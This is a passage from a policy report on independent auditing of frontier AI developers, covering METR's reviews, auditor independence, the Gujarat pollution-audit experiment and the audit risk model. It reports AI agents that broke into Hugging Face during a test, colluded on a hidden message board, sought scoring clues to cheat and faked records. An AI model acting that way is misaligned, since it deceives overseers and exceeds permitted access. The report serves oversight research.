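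The reviewers could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model, and they describe no new tests of the model for the review. They considered testing Anthropic's monitoring on their own data set, but decided against it after Anthropic's researchers helped persuade them that the behaviours in the data were too different from those the company monitored for.

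The review fits AAL-1 only roughly. Ten weeks of work on an unredacted safety argument is closer to AAL-2. The single interview and heavy reliance on the company's answers are typical of AAL-1, and the lack of new testing falls below it. AAL-1 still seems the fairest label, because the conclusion would not have been reliable if the company had tried hard to deceive the reviewers.

METR has since reviewed other Anthropic reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version dated February 11 and one of a version it received on March 3. It expected Anthropic to change the public report to match the newer version in content, though not necessarily in wording. Readers therefore had to know which version each review covered. The later review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found that the evidence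 was generally clear but that more analysis would have helped in places.

In May, METR reached a much less favourable conclusion about a different claim. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development, though this does not mean that the risk was high. Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of the model, but the reviewers thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The review shows that METR was willing to publish an unfavourable opinion about a company on which it depends for access.

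The May review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. A longer examination produces more evidence, but the developer may have moved to a newer model by the time it ends.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how the test was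 scored, so that they could cheat.

The investigators had access to some material that belongs at AAL-2 or above. They read or searched about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not themselves take data from OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had isolated after the incident.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. These excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its planned remedies and a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation explained an event and did not test a developer's claim, so strictly speaking it has no AAL.

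For the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to its sender. Based on this sample, it estimated that the agents in its data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

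Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The copies made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The same model had also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Agents had faked some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the examples the investigators found were small experiments.

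OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators reported that, unless they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. A reader can take this admission as a reason to be cautious about the report's tone, and perhaps to trust the investigators a little more.

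The six-day visit was shorter than an engagement at any AAL, yet the investigators saw things that an AAL-1 examiner would not. They used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits, which alone is within the estimated price range of an entire AAL-1 engagement, so the estimates may be too low for cases with very large amounts of data. The Decoder reports that METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, which would also trace the causes back to the model's training, could take weeks or months.

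### Whether AAL-2 has arrived

Brundage and colleagues forecast that AAL-2 would become feasible in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. METR's work up to August did not reach AAL-2. In its reviews, METR assessed the developer's arguments without repeating the tests behind them, and its investigation at OpenAI was too short and too narrow.

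Access improved in the autumn. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Accenture evaluators would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They could watch models during training, follow decisions about them and question staff. This fits Brundage's prediction to Fortune (2026) in January that existing auditing and testing firms might take up the work. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members use company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

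On paper, this access matches AAL-2 and in some ways exceeds it. Standard methods are further behind. Anthropic wrote in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* made the same point about AI auditing in general. The forecast was about feasibility, so the lack of a finished AAL-2 audit by mid-2026 does not refute it. But it looks somewhat optimistic, because the access came late and one of its two conditions remained unmet months later.

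More access alone will not produce AAL-2 either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Outside review is also still irregular. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

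The attack on Hugging Face strengthens the case for going beyond AAL-1. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but the facts support it. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and an AAL-1 audit of an OpenAI product would not have covered that model.

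### Matching the level to the decision

Anyone choosing a level can start with the cost of a wrong conclusion. Suppose an insurer would lose $50 million if it covered the assistant and the refusal claim was false, and AAL-2 costs $500,000 more than AAL-1. The extra work is worth buying if it lowers the chance of wrongly endorsing the claim by at least one percentage point, since 1% of $50 million is $500,000. If the loss would be only $1 million, the chance would have to fall by at least 50 percentage points, and AAL-1 would probably be the better choice.

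Nobody knows the probability of error at each level, but for this calculation the insurer only has to judge whether a one-point reduction is plausible. The result depends on whose losses are counted. A developer that chooses its own level has little reason to count harm to strangers, so it will tend to choose a lower level than the public would want.

The choice also depends on the developer's incentive to deceive, which a larger budget does not always counter. An examiner at AAL-2 still assumes that the developer is not actively lying. That may be reasonable for a claim about tax questions, but it is riskier when an honest answer would delay a product worth billions. If AAL-3 is not available, the parties can narrow the claim to something the examiner can check with less help from the developer, such as how the public app behaves on accounts the examiner opened without telling anyone.

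It can also make sense to start at AAL-1 and continue only if testing doesn't refute the claim, because finding a clear failure takes much less access than ruling one out. If a few weeks of testing showed the assistant complying with 5% of the requests in the defined set, the developer would have to withdraw or correct its claim, and nobody would need to pay for months of interviews.

Some decisions call for a level of assurance that does not exist yet. For example, two governments would need AAL-4 to rely on each other's claims that they were not secretly training dangerous models, because a wrong conclusion could be disastrous and both sides would have strong reasons to cheat. An AAL-2 report would not be enough, because each government would have to assume that the other was not deceiving it, which is what they need to verify.

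## Appointing an independent and competent examiner

Readers of a report need an examiner who can find problems and is willing to report them. A White House accord with large AI companies, dated September 29, 2026, calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but does not define who qualifies or what independence requires. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could meet this commitment with assessments of very different rigour. The criticism is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain from stricter rules.

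Accountants distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind is the ability to reach a conclusion without giving in to pressure. An examiner lacks independence in appearance if an informed outsider would reasonably doubt their independence of mind. Appearance matters because readers cannot see what the examiner was thinking.

### How an examiner loses independence

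An examiner paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy, and can often do so without lying. In the refusal example, many replies will be hard to classify, and lenient scoring might lower the failure rate from 1.3% to 0.8%, below the 1% limit. Payment by the developer is therefore most harmful when the result is close to the limit.

If the developer also chooses the examiner, it can look for a lenient one, who may still be sincere. Suppose a claim is false and each of five examiners independently has a 10% chance of endorsing it. A developer that could predict their decisions would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding at least one who would endorse it.

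A developer that sets the scope of an examination can get an accurate report that leaves out the main risks. METR's investigation at OpenAI, for example, did not assess how well the company's safeguards worked. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement.

A developer that controls access also has influence over later work, because an examiner who writes a harsh report may not be invited back. METR's investigators admitted that this kind of concern had affected some of their drafting. Control over publication is a worse problem. If developers can block reports, ten favourable ones prove little, because outsiders don't know how many unfavourable ones exist.

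Two problems arise when an examiner also sells other services to the developer. An examiner who helped design the developer's filters would be judging their own work, and would probably overlook the same weaknesses they missed during design. An examiner who earns more from consulting for the developer than from the audit also has more to lose by writing an unfavorable report.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to set rules against some of these conflicts. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories and says that developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also says that evaluators should keep full editorial control, and that developers should be able to redact only for limited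 reasons and a limited time. Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an embedded evaluator is hard to reconcile with the rule against other significant business, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude.

The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman writes that many of the forum's members share funders and have staff who used to work for developers.

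Bak-Coleman's conclusion that the evaluations are clearly captured is stronger than this evidence supports. The ties give evaluators a motive for leniency, but they don't show that any particular finding was wrong. METR's unfavourable review of Anthropic's argument in May 2026 is some evidence against capture, although a single review is little guide to how often evaluators hold back.

### The experiment in Gujarat

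Measuring how much conflicts of interest distort audits is difficult because the correct audit result is usually unknown and lenient auditors may attract worse clients. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, that overcame both problems.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire auditors who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Even so, some auditors probably never took the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, which for most of them was well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples,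 and auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300.

The researchers and the regulator studied all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
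3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors.

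Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the particle limit, while the back-checks found 14% there. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants in the new one, so better incentives, and not just better auditors, must explain much of the improvement.

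The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

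Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but they did not randomise this part. In 2015 the regulator issued new guidelines that require auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

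### How far the results apply to AI

The old system in Gujarat is probably the most useful part of the study for AI policy. It required auditors to be qualified, rotated them and penalized lying. Auditors still falsified their readings because plants chose and paid them and hardly anyone checked. An AI audit scheme with the same rules and incentives could fail in the same way.

Back-checks would suit the claim about refusals. A second examiner could resend a random 20% of the requests to the same configuration and compare the failure rates, allowing for ordinary variation in the answers. Back-checks would work less well for a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable, because there is no correct answer against which to check an examiner's judgment. Paying examiners for accuracy would then reward them for agreeing with each other.

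Random assignment would also be harder. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, but far fewer organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth. An examiner also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better when learning about a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. They note that auditors in markets with few firms have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but doubt that this is enough without oversight.

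The auditors in Gujarat were also making up numbers, whereas AI evaluators may be more likely to choose an easy test or tone down a criticism. Repeating the measurements would not reveal either. Even in Gujarat, the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### What inspectors find in company audits

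The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors review financial auditors' work but do not redo the companies' accounts.

The main measure is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning that the firm "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence to support its opinion(s)". Flook (2026) reports in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* that the rate for the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had 5%, PricewaterhouseCoopers 9% and KPMG 13%. The rate was much higher at two somewhat smaller firms, Grant Thornton (33%) and BDO (34%). The rate for all inspected firms was 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB. In a separate programme, inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they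 selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

A company's accounts can be accurate even if the audit was deficient. For example, the goods on its books might be in the warehouse even though the auditor never confirmed it. Similarly, if an AI examiner endorsed the refusal claim without checking which configuration customers were using, the claim could be true, but the examiner would not have the evidence to say so.

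The rates are also a poor estimate of quality across all audits, because inspectors pick many audits that look risky. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) stresses that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. This is correct, although the Center represents audit firms and the point serves their interests.

The latest improvement may not be entirely genuine. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17% for the four largest firms. Kramer puts the odds of a drop to 8% by chance at 1 in 14,000. The drop followed the replacement of all but one of the PCAOB's board members, and the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's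 all had the same date. Kramer suspects that the board or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it, removed some of the inspectors' findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The statistics rule out bad luck in sampling as an explanation for the earlier rates, but they don't show whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient.

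### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to have someone other than the developer pay the examiner. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes an independently managed pooled fund, with published criteria for who counts as an independent assessor. Research on credit ratings gives this idea some support. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

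Changing who pays does little if the developer still chooses the examiner. Duflo and colleagues think plants in Gujarat would have kept looking for lenient auditors if central payment had been the only reform. The new funder can have conflicts of interest too. Developers could threaten to stop contributing to a fund, and a charity's donors may own shares in AI companies.

Cooling-off periods deal with job offers and recent employment. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm cannot audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked for the firm on the company's audit within the past year. A similar rule for AI could stop evaluators from examining a recent employer or joining a developer soon after examining it. But many of the people who understand how frontier models are trained learned it at a developer. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of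 the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), from an agency of the US Commerce Department, reported concerns that there were too few people qualified to evaluate AI. A long ban would also make some of their knowledge out of date, because the field changes within months. A narrower rule could bar people only from examining their former employer, and require them to withdraw from an examination if they start discussing a job with the developer.

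Accreditation would help customers who cannot judge an examiner's skill themselves. But it does little to prevent bias, as the certified auditors in Gujarat showed. AI examiners also don't yet have settled methods for an accreditor to test. If the requirements were mainly about paperwork, large firms could meet them easily while small teams of capable testers struggled.

An overseer on the PCAOB model would inspect examiners' files, publish its findings and punish poor work. Without the PCAOB, nobody would know how often the largest accounting firms sign opinions without enough evidence. The best argument against relying on such a body is its vulnerability to political pressure, as the PCAOB's recent history shows. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, and the board survived only because the Senate removed the provision. Its budget has since fallen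 by 9% and its staff by about 5%, according to Canadian Accountant. An AI overseer would face similar pressure, and would have to recruit inspectors from the same small pool of experts as the examiners.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about a different kind of body, an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July 2026 essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers. This body would itself be an examiner, so someone independent of the industry would still have to check its work.

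The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these remedies. It proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by an opt-in industry fee, that would accredit auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. Of the proposals for AI, this is the closest to the Gujarat reforms, because developers would neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. To match those reforms fully, the clearinghouse would also need to repeat a random share of the auditors' tests.

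The opt-in fee is a weakness because the developers with the most to hide could stay out unless customers, insurers or a law required them to join. The clearinghouse's political independence is also in doubt, since it would depend on government oversight and the federation itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. Developers might also resist giving their secrets to an examiner they did not choose. Even so, the proposal seems stronger than any of the single remedies, because paying examiners differently, accrediting them or inspecting them does not by itself stop a developer from choosing a lenient one.

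### Accounting firms and specialist evaluators

An examiner's independence is of little use if they lack the skills to carry out the examination. Accounting firms are used to testing records and controls, documenting their evidence and having others review it. Specialist evaluators know how to draw out a model's abilities and get past its safeguards. Desai argues that an examination needs both kinds of expertise and that neither qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

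The right mix of examiners depends on the claim. An accountant is well placed to check whether two people approved every release. Specialists are better suited to checking a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because they can recognise a weak test. The refusal claim needs specialists to attack the filters and accountants, or people with similar training, to check that nobody changed the configuration or removed unfavourable results.

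Accounting firms have the advantage of size. The UK had more than 524 companies in its AI assurance market in 2024, but independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn that if traditional auditors take over, these firms could replace ambitious technical methods with standard procedures, or dilute them through subcontracting and tight deadlines. They were writing about audits of online platforms, but the same commercial pressures would apply to audits of language models.

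It is reasonable for accountants and technical testers to work together, and some have begun to. Desai describes a new offering from the AICPA and AIUC (an AI insurance and certification company) that combines an accountant's examination of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant may use an outside expert's work but remains responsible for the conclusion, so the accountant who signs has to understand the technical tests well enough to challenge them.

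### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even a skilled examiner relies on employees to explain records and point out what is missing. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about contact with METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts.

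OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the violations in more detail.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals might have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

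The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, even one to an examiner it invited, and a policy on sensitive information can also be a convenient excuse. Either way, the case shows a weakness in examinations. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell examiners as little as possible. The examiner might then complete every planned interview without learning that someone had kept quiet about a failed test.

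The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published three weeks before the dismissals were announced, asks developers to allow candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but its condition on retaliation protects the evaluators and does not mention the employees who talk to them. Before starting work, an examiner could ask the developer for a written rule on what staff may disclose, a confidential way for them to disclose it, and a promise not to punish anyone who follows the rule. The examiner should also ask to be told if anyone who has given evidence is dismissed or reassigned. A developer could still break the promise, but employees would know what they were allowed to say.

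## Planning by risk and gathering evidence

An examiner has limited time and should spend most of it where the claim is most likely to be wrong. Financial auditors plan their work around three risks, which together determine how likely they are to endorse a false claim. An examiner of AI can plan the same way, although the risks are harder to estimate.

### The audit risk model

Three things have to happen before an examiner endorses a materially false claim. Something makes the claim false, the developer's own checks miss the problem, and then the examiner misses it too. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the audit risk:

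audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines *inherent risk* as how prone a claim is to material misstatement before considering the company's controls. This risk is high for the refusal claim because a slight rewording can get a harmful answer from a model that has just refused, staff may change the filters several times over the summer, and the developer wants to report a low failure rate. In audits of online platforms, the European Commission also wants auditors to consider who typically uses the service, such as children.

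*Control risk* is the chance that the developer's controls fail to prevent or catch a misstatement in time. A control might be a second person who rescores some of the answers, or an automatic test that runs after every change to the filters. The filters themselves are better treated as part of the system the claim describes.

*Detection risk* is the chance that the examiner's procedures miss a material misstatement that got past the controls. The examiner can lower this risk by choosing better procedures, timing them better or doing more of them, but can only assess the other two risks.

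Suppose the examiner wants an audit risk of 5%, the figure in an illustration from the PCAOB's *AS 2315*. The examiner has no reason to think the claim is safe from error, and so sets inherent risk at 100%. Tests of the controls suggest that they would catch a material error about half the time, which makes control risk 50%. The highest acceptable detection risk is then:

detection risk = 5% ÷ (100% × 50%) = 10%

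All 1,000 of 1,000 such claims would start out false, and the controls would correct 500. The examiner would catch 450 of the other 500 and endorse 50. If the examiner cannot rely on the controls, control risk is 100% and detection risk must be 5%. The examiner then has to catch 950 of the 1,000 false claims, which takes more test requests.

Combining several procedures can reduce the chance of missing a false claim. Suppose that comparing the summer's failure rate with user complaints and earlier quarters would miss a false claim half the time. The request tests could then have a 20% chance of missing it, and the chance that both procedures miss it would be 10% (50% × 20%).

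These percentages are planning aids, not literal probabilities. Setting inherent and control risk at 100% means only that the examiner gets no assurance from either. If both were really 100%, the claim would certainly be false and nobody would need to examine it. A 5% audit risk also doesn't mean that 5% of endorsed claims are false. In the first example, the examiner would endorse 50 false claims and at most 500 true ones, so at least 9% of the endorsed claims would be false.

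### Objections to the model

One objection is that the three risks are not independent. A developer in a hurry may make more mistakes, check its work less carefully and give the examiner poorer records. Suppose an examiner examines equal numbers of careful and careless developers. For the careful ones, inherent and control risk are both 20% and detection risk is 5%. For the careless ones, inherent and control risk are both 80% and detection risk is 35%. Multiplying the averages (50%, 50% and 20%) gives an audit risk of 5%, but the actual average audit risk is about 11%.

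Multiplying the risks is still correct if the examiner estimates each one for the particular developer and assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. The PCAOB defines detection risk this way, as the chance of missing an error that has occurred and that controls have not caught, but the same appendix confusingly calls the risks "independent". If auditors find more errors than they had planned for, the PCAOB expects them to revise their risk assessments and reconsider any other tests based on those assessments.

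A second objection is that the inputs are matters of judgment. An examiner with a small budget could choose a control risk of 30% instead of 50%, which would raise the acceptable detection risk from 10% to 17%. The PCAOB concedes that the model is not a formula containing every relevant factor, but argues that auditors make these judgments anyway and some prefer to make them explicitly. It also limits their discretion by requiring them to test controls before relying on them. This is a reasonable defence of using the model to plan, but the result is no more reliable than the judgments behind it, so readers should be able to see them. The European Commission requires platform auditors to publish a reasoned analysis of all three risks for each legal obligation, though it does not require them to multiply the risks.

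New AI systems also have no track record. An accountant can draw on decades of experience of how companies misstate their accounts, but an examiner of a new model has little comparable experience to use. A cautious examiner would set inherent and control risk at 100% and do more testing. That does not help in estimating detection risk, because nobody knows how often specialist teams fail to find an ability that a model has.

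The PCAOB's version of the model assumes that the risk of using the wrong procedure, or of failing to recognise an error, is negligible. For AI, it may be the largest risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the examiner's attacks are too weak to get past filters that a skilled attacker could beat. Detection risk is then at least 20% however many requests the examiner sends, and with a control risk of 50%, audit risk is at least 10%. This objection seems the most serious of the three. An examiner could roughly estimate this risk by having a colleague plant weaknesses in a test system and counting how many the team finds, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones.

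### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines *sufficiency* as the quantity of evidence and *appropriateness* as its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. An examiner needs more evidence when the risk is higher, and less when the evidence is better. More evidence of the same kind does not make up for poor quality. For example, if ten engineers all repeat what their manager told them, interviewing all ten adds little to interviewing one.

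Relevant evidence bears directly on the claim, comes from the right period and is detailed enough to test it. Ten thousand requests sent in May are weak evidence about an assistant's behaviour from July to September. The starting point also matters. An auditor who checks only the debts listed in a company's accounts will not find the ones it left out, and an examiner who picks systems to test from the developer's own list will not find an undisclosed one. To find it, the examiner would have to start from another source, such as records of computing use.

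The PCAOB prefers outside and first-hand evidence, and considers originals more reliable than copies. A company's own records are more reliable if it has good controls over them, and auditors must test their accuracy and completeness before using them. For fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, the PCAOB (2025) also requires auditors to evaluate outside information that a company passes on in electronic form. Auditors must find out how the company received and handled the information, and test either whether the company changed it or whether the company's controls would have prevented changes. An AI examiner could treat a cloud provider's usage records or a contractor's test results the same way if the developer passes them on.

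Applying these principles to AI claims gives a rough ranking, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | Example for the refusal claim | Strengths and weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written representation | A manager signs a statement that the filters stayed in place all summer | Makes someone answerable for the statement, but adds no independent support |
| Interview | An engineer explains how staff change the filters | Allows follow-up questions and comparison between accounts; depends on memory and candour |
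| Internal document | A release policy or a report on earlier tests | Staff often wrote it before the examination began; may describe intentions, not practice |
| Log | An automatic record of every filter change | Dates from the time of the event; may be incomplete or altered |
| Repeat of the developer's evaluation | The examiner reruns the developer's test and rescores the answers | Can reveal errors and selective reporting; keeps any flaws in the test's design |
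| The examiner's own test | The examiner sends new requests that the developer has not seen | Direct and independent; only as good as the examiner's skill |

The PCAOB does not consider questioning staff enough on its own to reduce audit risk to a low level or to conclude that a control works. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI once gave METR a written assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. This was useful because METR would have known to look further if OpenAI had reported a contradiction, but the assurance still rested only on the company's word.

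The ranking orders evidence by reliability, but a lower-ranked type can be better evidence if it is more relevant to the claim. For a claim that two people approve every release, a complete approval log is much better evidence than any test of the model. Documents also differ in what they can show. Homewood and colleagues describe a minimal compliance review that uses only information about how a company intends to govern itself, such as organisation charts and public statements. A reviewer could use these to confirm that the company has an approval rule, but would need staff interviews and technical records to confirm that anyone follows it.

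Sources sometimes disagree. If an engineer says the filters never changed but the log records three changes, the examiner has to find out why and consider whether other evidence from the same source is still reliable. Guarding against deliberate forgery requires further precautions.

### Testing controls and testing outcomes

An examiner tests controls to see whether the developer's checks work, and tests outcomes to see whether the claim is true. To test controls for the refusal claim, the examiner might take a random sample of the summer's filter changes and look for a dated rerun of the safety tests after each one. To test outcomes, the examiner would send requests to the assistant and score the answers.

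Tests of controls can cover a whole summer with little work if the records are good, whereas an examiner who sends requests to the assistant learns only how it behaved at that time. But controls can work as designed while the claim is false, for example if the developer's safety tests contain only easy requests. The claim can also be true even though a control lapsed. The PCAOB points out that a payment without the required approval may still be proper. Similarly, a filter may work well even if nobody retested it. The PCAOB suggests that auditors might tolerate lapses in up to about 5% of cases if they plan to rely heavily on a control and have no other evidence that it works. If they plan to rely on it less, or have other evidence, 10% or more may be reasonable.

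Some controls leave no records. For example, a developer might keep the people who write its safety tests apart from those who train the filters, so that nobody trains the filters on the test questions. There may be no documents of this separation to sample, so the examiner would have to watch people work and ask questions. But people may follow the rules more carefully when an examiner is present.

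One sample can sometimes serve both purposes. An examiner could take a set of answers from the developer's own tests, check whether a second person reviewed each score, and then rescore each answer. The examiner needs to evaluate missing reviews and wrong scores separately, since they are evidence about different things.

European Union rules for auditing platforms combine the two methods. The European Commission requires auditors to test a platform's controls in every audit, and to test compliance directly when they have reasonable doubts or otherwise think it necessary. For chat functions based on large language models, it advises auditors to assess the controls first, then choose tests based on how strong those controls are. That order is efficient, but a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability still needs independent tests, however good the controls look.

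### What each type of access allows

The quality of an examiner's own tests depends heavily on access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the original case for giving auditors more access. As far as the public knew, outside audits of leading proprietary models had until then relied mainly on black-box access.

With black-box access, an examiner can prove that a failure exists by finding one. If the examiner draws requests at random from a defined set, they can also estimate the failure rate for that set, which is the evidence needed to test the refusal claim. But they cannot show that no request would succeed. Casper and colleagues add that black-box tests are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The examiner also usually cannot test the filters separately from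 the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system regardless of how that system works internally. This is a good reason never to rely on documents alone.

Black-box access can be more or less extensive. Charnock and colleagues include in it the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training and versions with the filters off. Examiners need these to test a claim that a model lacks an ability, because they may otherwise mistake a refusal for inability.

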